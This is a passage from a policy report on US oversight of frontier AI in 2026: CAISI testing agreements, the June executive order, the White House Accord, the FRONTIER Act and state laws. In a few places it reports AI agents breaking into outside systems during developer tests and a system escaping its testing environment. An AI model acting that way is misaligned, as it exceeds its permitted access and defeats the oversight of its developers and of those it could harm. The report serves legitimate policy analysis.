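CAISI's position is weak. No statute establishes it permanently. One director lost the job after four days in April 2026, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, and his successor resigned within months. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and a seventh of what Heim and Koessler estimated one training run at the 10^26 threshold would cost.

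In early November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees might soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and money.

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 29 September, Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October, CAISSI's partnership with the company Scale produced DualChem, a public benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*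 (2026). A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, so publishing one is different from publishing what the center found in a company's unreleased model.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), news reports the day before CAISI's May announcement said the administration was considering executive action on cybersecurity that might include pre-clearance of new models. Trump then scheduled a signing ceremony but called it off, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. He later signed a narrower order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

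Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and a voluntary framework for testing the most capable ones.

The order calls these models "covered frontier models" but doesn't define them. It told agencies to set a threshold of cyber ability, and the Director of the NSA decides which models meet it after consulting officials from the White House and other agencies. This threshold could cover a small, efficient model that Biden's compute threshold would have missed, but only after there is a model to test and its developer has submitted it.

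A developer that takes part can do three things under the framework:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, which would get early access so they could strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

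The order counts the 30 days back from the earlier release to partners, though press reports often describe it as a 30-day review before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to some banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 15 April. The government could start testing on 30 January, 75 days before the public release. Under BIS's proposed rule, by contrast, a company could have handed over its red-team results weeks after the public got the model.

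However, "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA three days would still comply with the order's wording. The order also doesn't specify what happens if a company skips the partners and releases a model directly to the public, or if it never releases the model but uses it heavily inside the company.

The focus on cyber ability is another limit. A model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI might test it for biological risks if its developer had signed one of the separate agreements.

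Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore release a covered model without waiting for the government's opinion. The sentence doesn't mention reporting, though, and another part of Trump's order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. These include the Secretary of Commerce's authority under section 705, so the order doesn't prevent BIS from sending AI companies another mandatory survey.

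### A framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August, the White House announced it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there were no plans to publish the details. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that only participating companies would see the details.

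Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, calls these "secret safety measures" and reports that lawmakers have attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Most of what officials have disclosed was already in the June order. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, says the tests assess a model's offensive cyber abilities, but quotes no published threshold or testing schedule.

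CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and the two sides reached an agreement that month. But around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

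The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If the NSA published the exact hacking tasks, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and hostile governments would learn what worries US officials. But officials could publish the framework's rules without publishing its tests. Outsiders could then find out how long reviews last, who sees the results, and what officials do when they think a model is too dangerous. BIS published its proposed rule for public comment and planned to keep only the companies' answers confidential.

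A commentator at Semafor pointed out that the United States doesn't use secret tests to approve drugs or check the safety of cars. But he thought the government had little to hide yet, because officials were still working out how to test AI models. If so, the public is missing only unfinished test methods, though outside experts could still help improve them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, is not on the list.

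Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. **Monitoring** of its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and measures to stop them from hacking into systems.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether the monitoring works and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
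4. **An independent committee of the board** that oversees the process and receives the reports.

None of these commitments gives the government any information. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors report to the company's board, and no one is required to send their reports to an agency. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also names no common auditor or standard testing method. Two companies could therefore hire auditors that ask quite different questions, and each could truthfully say it had kept its promise.

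The Accord could still indirectly improve what the government learns. A company with a capable auditor would know more about its own models, so it would have more to tell CAISI, or BIS if mandatory reporting returned. Biden's order did not require companies to run tests, and the Accord partly fills that gap for its six signatories, as long as they keep their word.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws' *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).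 As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the signatories were keeping their promises.

### How the arrangements compare

The Accord doesn't send information to the government, so the following table leaves it out. The last column describes how BIS's 2024 proposal would have worked if BIS had finalized it.

| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order | Compelled reports |
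|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Any developer that chooses to take part | Every US company above the compute or cluster threshold |
| What the government does | Tests the model | Tests the model | Reads the company's answers |
| Main subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Cyber ability | Training plans, clusters, security and red-team results |
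| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Every quarter, whatever the release date |
| Secrecy | CAISI has stopped publishing its findings | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework | Public rule, confidential answers |
| If a company refuses | No known legal penalty | No penalty in the order | Subpoena, court order, fine or prison |
| How long it lasts | As long as both sides cooperate | Until a president revokes it | Until BIS repeals the rule or section 705 expires |

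The two approaches cover such different subjects that neither could fully replace the other. By testing a model, CAISI can learn whether it writes working attack code, but not whether the developer's weights are easy to steal or whether the company plans to train a much larger model. A developer might volunteer these facts, and CAISI's press release mentions "information-sharing", but nothing public obliges the developer to share them.

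### The case for cooperation

A tester with access to a model can find things that its developer missed. Suppose a developer's red team tries fifty hacking tasks, gets working code for twelve and accurately reports that number to BIS. A government tester might know a better way to prompt the model and get working code for twenty-five. Government experts can also draw on classified information that they couldn't put in a questionnaire.

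Direct testing is even more useful for AI agents, which take many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator who reads the whole record might discover that the agent made a serious mistake along the way, which a company's summary of its red-team results could easily omit. Kapoor also said that no standard process exists yet for testing how safely agents behave in the real world, so even with access, CAISI may not know what to look for.

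CAISI's 40 evaluations are the best evidence for voluntary cooperation. A developer that resents an order might answer only the exact question asked, while one that hopes for useful advice has a reason to show testers more. But CAISI's total includes tests whose scope and results are mostly unpublished, and a quick check of a finished model counts the same as a month of work on an early version.

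The government can use both voluntary agreements and compulsory reporting. BIS could require companies to report their plans and security measures, while CAISI continued to test models by agreement. Government lawyers might even argue that the power to inspect property under section 705 covers models. No court seems to have considered that argument, though, and testing a model requires a good deal of help from its developer.

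### The case against relying on it

A voluntary arrangement is least reliable when a company expects bad test results. Suppose a developer learns three weeks before launch that its new model is far better at attacking power grids than any earlier model, and a rival plans to launch in the same week. Under the June order, the developer could decline to submit the model, submit it for only a few days, or release it while testers were still working. The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers might not take part, that the criteria might cover too few models, and that the review might be too short to find the danger.

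No company is publicly known to have refused a CAISI test or withdrawn a model from one. This is only mildly reassuring, because CAISI can't speak freely and the framework is secret, so the public might never hear about a refusal. If a company defied a subpoena under section 705, the government would have to go to court, where a refusal would be much harder to hide.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had agreements with CAISI in 2026 when their models broke into outside systems during tests. Those agreements covered access to models, which is different from information about accidents in a company's own tests. The companies may have told CAISI privately, but nothing published shows that the agreements gave officials an early warning. BIS's quarterly reports would probably also have been too slow to give early warning of the Hugging Face break-in.

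So far, the government has also been a less steady partner than the companies. All five agreements appear to have remained in force while the White House silenced CAISI, kept it out of meetings and went through two directors. A mandatory rule might not have prevented this, since officials who don't want safety information can ignore the reports. But BIS would still have had them on file for others to read later.

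Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the closest thing to a test of what happens when officials worry about a particular model. It is very good at finding software flaws, and the debate over it probably helped shape the June order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Anthropic had given some organizations access so they could fix flaws the model had found. Westword reported that the White House objected when the company wanted to include more organizations. The Congressional Research Service also mentions the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber abilities, but doesn't name the model or the power officials used.

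These accounts suggest that the White House can influence a release even when the formal arrangement is voluntary. They are less helpful for judging what information the government gets from voluntary testing, because they don't show whether CAISI's tests played any part in its decisions. The Pentagon had also already threatened and blacklisted Anthropic, which may have given the company unusual reasons to comply or to resist.

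The same history might discourage companies from showing the government too much. On 5 June, three days after the order on testing, Trump signed a memorandum that directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals". Some of the agencies that test a model for danger may therefore also want to use it.

Compelled reporting carries the same risk, but section 705 at least makes a willful leak a crime. The June order calls for "appropriate" protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and leaves the details to the unpublished framework. The Congressional Research Service also warns that government systems holding sensitive model details could attract hackers. The reports to BIS would have created the same danger.

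### Proposals to strengthen the June order

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, proposes two changes that would keep the system voluntary. Liu is mainly concerned that the Director of the NSA helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. No outside expert is involved, so nobody would be in a position to catch a mistake.

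Liu wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government and already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use.

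Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centers already work for the Defense Department. The added time may be a bigger problem than the added cost. If the government has a model for 30 days and the assessor needs ten of them, the NSA loses a third of its testing period unless the two can work at the same time. The centers would also be less independent of the NSA than of AI companies, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, their main customer. They might hesitate to say that an NSA benchmark was badly designed.

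Liu's other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. The criteria would be based on what an organization does, and NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency before publishing them. The order doesn't say how an organization qualifies, so a water company that was turned down couldn't tell whether it had failed a security check or lacked political connections.

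Published criteria could help attackers guess which organizations hold powerful models, and companies might misrepresent themselves to qualify. But criteria based on an organization's function would reveal fairly little, since attackers already know that banks and power companies are important. The proposal would make access to covered models fairer and easier to check, but a developer could still keep its model out of the process.

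## Can this kind of reporting take the place of an act of Congress?

This kind of reporting can only partly replace an act of Congress. Under section 705, the Commerce Department could collect most of the information that recent AI laws make companies report, and it could start much sooner than Congress could pass a law. It couldn't use that section to make companies hire auditors, to protect employees who report dangers, or to hold back a model. Those measures need a statute, and as of 3 December 2026 Congress had not passed one for frontier AI, though California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had.

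### The arguments over using an existing power

The argument for relying on the DPA is mostly about timing. If Congress legislates before anyone knows which tests matter, it may write the wrong ones into law, whereas BIS can rewrite its questions every quarter without a vote. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI companies. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of statements about a House bill, he warns that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work. He proposes a statute that leaves the details to private verifiers, but his worry applies to any detailed law.

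Congress might also learn from DPA reports what a good law should contain. But the reports are confidential, and Congress learned almost nothing publicly from the 2024 survey.

Others see the reports as a stopgap. When Biden signed his order, he said Congress still needed to act. Charlie Bullock, whose 2024 paper mostly defended the legality of the reports, now calls a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". But he thinks passing it is "a pretty heavy lift", which is the best reason for a stopgap. BIS took 88 days to prepare and send a mandatory survey. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill, which is fast for Congress, but more than four months later they were still rewriting it.

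Mehra objects that a president who supervises AI under a production law is doing Congress's job. She says Biden treated AI partly as a speculative future threat, and she doesn't think the Defense Production Act covers crises that have yet to emerge. She also calls his order a "problematic precedent". Biden had used the Act to learn about safeguards, but in 2026 a Pentagon official who wanted fewer of them threatened to use it against Anthropic, which gives her some support.

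Events since 2025 don't give much support to the related worry that executive action lets Congress avoid the question. After Trump revoked the order in January 2025, Congress could no longer point to a federal reporting duty as a reason not to act, but another eighteen months passed before anyone introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, reports that Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, explained her support by pointing to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Accidents and state laws seem to have moved Congress more than the absence of an executive order did.

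Some people think no mandatory reporting is needed. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation opposed the BIS rule as a burden and a danger to trade secrets. The Trump White House has opposed even a fairly light state requirement. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

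The best evidence for this view is that the public learned about the accidents of 2026 without any federal reporting law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their models, though in OpenAI's case the victim, Hugging Face, went public first. If a model escapes its developer's control without attacking anyone outside the company, there is no victim to report it, and the company could keep the accident secret.

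### What legislatures have chosen

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first US law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the first draft of the federal bill appeared. The table compares the California, New York and EU laws with the BIS proposal.

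| | Trigger | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal | Over 10^26 operations in a training run, or a large cluster | None | BIS | $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
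| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two states kept the threshold from Biden's order, while the EU's is ten times lower. All three laws call for faster reporting of accidents than BIS did. The EU law is vague about the deadline, but a code of practice that most leading developers have signed gives them two to fifteen days to report, depending on the harm.

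The EU is also stricter about early warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The hypothetical company that decided on 10 February to begin a large training run would have had until 15 April to notify BIS, whereas the EU's rule would give it until 24 February.

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. This is close to what BIS proposed for red-team results, except that California's summary covers models the public may never see.

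However, a short deadline only helps if the law counts the accident as an incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could probably have said that California's 15-day deadline didn't apply to it as a loss of control.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains its three levels, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

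- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They would publish a report on each new model when they deploy it, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the department.
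- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would also hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

Of the main federal bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to writing section 4.2 of Biden's order into law. It has the same compute threshold and sends reports to the same department, though to a new Under Secretary for AI Security instead of BIS. BIS left open whether to count the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill counts them together, so a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by calling them separate runs.

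But the bill leaves out two parts of Biden's order. Companies wouldn't have to give notice of planned training runs, and owners of large computing clusters wouldn't have to report those clusters. The registration form covers a developer's name, offices, main owners and contacts. If Congress passed the bill, the government might still want to use section 705 to ask companies what they planned to train and where.

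### Tests and audits

BIS's proposed rule would have required companies to report the results of any tests they ran, but not to run tests. Better drafting couldn't have fixed that, because section 705 authorizes the government only to obtain information.

The EU AI Act fills this gap directly by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The American laws are less direct. California requires a large developer to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The FRONTIER Act would do the same, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the framework. A company that promised only to give its model a short multiple-choice quiz on biology might meet California's rule but not the federal one.

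Only a statute could make companies pay outsiders to check their work. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and ban companies from making an auditor's pay depend on the result. Its yearly audit would check whether the company had followed its own framework, which is easier to judge than whether the framework is good.

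For the very large developers, the bill would have a licensed verifier judge at least every six months whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had pointed out the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. That would give the verifier a reason to write down bad news, which companies reporting on themselves under the DPA lacked.

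Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules. He objects that under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still be the first to weigh a model's benefits and risks, though they have a strong incentive to release it. In his statement, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he credits the sponsors with adding a way for the government to halt a model. But a verifier would have to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce only if the danger was imminent. For a less urgent danger, the verifier would recommend changes, and the department's regulations would determine when the developer had to make them.

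### Incident reports

Incident reporting doesn't strictly need a new statute, because BIS could write a rule under section 705 requiring companies to report an accident within three days.

A statute would mainly add a serious penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, a late incident report could cost a company up to $1 million a day, while the DPA's maximum fine is $10,000. The company would have 72 hours to report an incident after it had good reason to believe that one had occurred, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone might die or be seriously hurt.

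If the bill had been law, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by 23 July, 84 days before BIS's October notice, assuming the break-in counted as a critical safety incident. The agents did not cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and the bill excludes some deceptive behavior during evaluations. The break-in fits best under "loss of control", for which the bill, unlike California's law, doesn't require an injury. But the bill doesn't define the phrase, so a company could argue that it hadn't lost control of agents it could still switch off.

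### Publication and whistleblowers

Because reports under section 705 are confidential, customers and outside researchers can't use them to compare two companies' testing.

The FRONTIER Act would require a company to publish its risk assessments and their results before or when it deployed a model. The company could redact trade secrets or dangerous details, but it would have to explain why and send the Under Secretary a full copy. It couldn't knowingly mislead readers. Requiring publication carries more First Amendment risk than requiring a private report, so Congress would have to draft the rule carefully.

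Whistleblower protection is an even clearer case for legislation. BIS can use section 705 to question a company's engineers under oath, but the section gives them no remedy if the company fires them for talking. SB 53 bans California's frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, included whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act dropped them, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, even though it would create a confidential channel that anyone could use to report incidents. An employee fired for using that channel would be protected only if some other law covered her.

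### Stopping a release

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Section 705 does not grant this power.

In the earlier hypothetical, a model that helps untrained people make a biological weapon is due for release in two weeks. The Secretary could make a preliminary decision and issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and could last up to 90 more days. The government could therefore hold back the model for about four and a half months before it needed a new finding to renew the order. If the company released the model anyway, it could owe up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

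The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issued an order, and it could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. The main dispute would probably be over the word "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending". The developer would argue that its filters made a catastrophe unlikely, and government scientists would reply that somebody would get past the filters.

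Emergency orders would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer stretch export controls or emergency powers for that purpose. But if the Secretary of Commerce refused to act, no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

### Money and staff

Section 705 provides no money for reviewing the reports. A statute can create an office and authorize funding, but Congress still has to appropriate the money. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every incident report from a developer, write several sets of regulations and license the verifiers, but its registration fees would cover only the cost of registration. Unless Congress also appropriated money for the other work, companies could face strict deadlines for sending reports to an office with few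 people to read them.

### Other federal bills

All the main bills were still unfinished in early December 2026, and those that don't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Bill | Main idea | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory federal testing before deployment | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports, audits and emergency orders | Introduced July 2026, under revision |
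| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders from the Department of Homeland Security | Introduced July 2026, not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause until a new safety agency exists | Introduced September 2026, not passed |

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who had proposed AI licensing in 2023, wrote the Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and ban developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill most directly addresses the weakness of the BIS rule, because federal testers would run the tests themselves. It would give the government far more control over releases than Biden claimed the power to exert.

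The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model and sets fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The bill would also require incident reports, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

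Descriptions of the bill differ on when officials could act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", while Tom's Hardware describes a power to act when a deployed model causes such harm. If officials had to wait for the harm, safety test results would be of little use in deciding when to issue an order. A kill switch also can't recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year.

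Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many more ideas. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban the release of AI "superintelligence" and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan would require developers to promptly report events such as losing control of an agent. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal would place a duty of care on AI developers and require regular risk assessments.

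The November elections probably improved the chances of some federal law. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. It also reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate incidents.

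Those majorities are still too small to pass a law without Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If Trump vetoed one, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Even if every Democrat voted yes, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### Federal rules and state laws

Section 705 doesn't mention state law, so developers would have had to report to BIS in addition to doing anything a state required. A developer might have had to describe the same accident to BIS, California and New York. California planned for some of this overlap, and its emergency office can let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's.

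The industry wants Congress to go further and replace state rules with a national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says that conflicting state requirements are especially hard on small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of laws that make a website check users' ages while restricting the personal information it can collect to do so. Those requirements do conflict, but they come from online safety rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and a company could satisfy both incident deadlines by meeting the shorter one.

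CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is of little use for judging frontier safety laws, which apply to only a handful of developers.

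Attempts to override state laws have mostly failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered too onerous (Executive Order 14365). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

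Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president can't cancel state laws by himself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that his group has made the same argument against the Federal Trade Commission. Mehra's complaint about Biden is similar, although he and Butler come from opposite sides of the debate over AI rules. Both say a president was using an order to do something only Congress can do.

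The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, even though the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

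Carson said the June draft turned a floor under state laws into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call (2026). That draft would have frozen state laws for three years, which led 203 state legislators to sign a letter against it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in December. The July bill would override a narrower range of state laws, but with no end date.

In a new summary on 19 November, Trahan proposed instead that the federal law override only weaker state laws and let states keep any that are more protective. Lau and colleagues say she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Under her proposal, courts would have to decide which laws are more protective, which could be hard when a state law requires faster reports and the federal law requires stricter audits. Companies would also lose much of the uniformity they wanted from a federal law,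 so they would have less reason to support it.

### What the companies want

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory federal safety regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In March 2025 it had asked the Trump administration to have federal law override state AI rules. The two requests are compatible, since a company can prefer one strict rule to fifty different ones. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law but said it would prefer a federal standard.

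Critics suspect that large companies favor regulation because it keeps out competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some executives wanted a government-approved cartel, protected from startups and from models whose weights anyone can download.

Fixed costs are a bigger burden for smaller firms. If a framework, an audit and the lawyers cost $5 million a year, that would be about 1.5 percent of yearly AI spending for a developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over three years, and 0.15 percent for one that just meets the $10 billion threshold. But a startup that never trains a model above 10^26 operations would have no obligations, and the most expensive requirement, the licensed verifier, applies only to the largest developers. Andreessen's criticism is stronger against a licensing system, in which a newcomer might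 have to wait for permission.

The verifiers would also depend on a few very rich customers. If only five companies have to hire one, losing a single client could ruin a verifier's business, so verifiers would have good reason to avoid upsetting their clients. The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and would have Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on the verifiers' independence.

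The revenue test may also exempt some companies that ought to be covered. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on a secret model and sold nothing would have less than $50 million in revenue, so it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. BIS's proposal would have required it to report the training run.

### How a statute can fall short

A statute can take years to take full effect after Congress passes it. If the FRONTIER Act as introduced became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to open the channel for incident reports. The first safety frameworks and audits would be due on 1 March 2028. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the department licensed the first available one, so the first assessments might not arrive until 2029.

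Carson points out that the bill would override state laws immediately. On his reading, California could lose its incident reports up to six months before the federal reporting channel opened. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wants states to keep their laws until the federal replacements are ready. In the meantime, the Commerce Department could use section 705 to collect some of the missing information, provided Congress had not let the DPA expire.

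Statutes can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with only 3 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce move the threshold in either direction, and the European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold.

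Legislators may also weaken a law before it takes effect. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and then delayed its start until 30 June 2026. While xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the act in court, the legislature replaced it with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".
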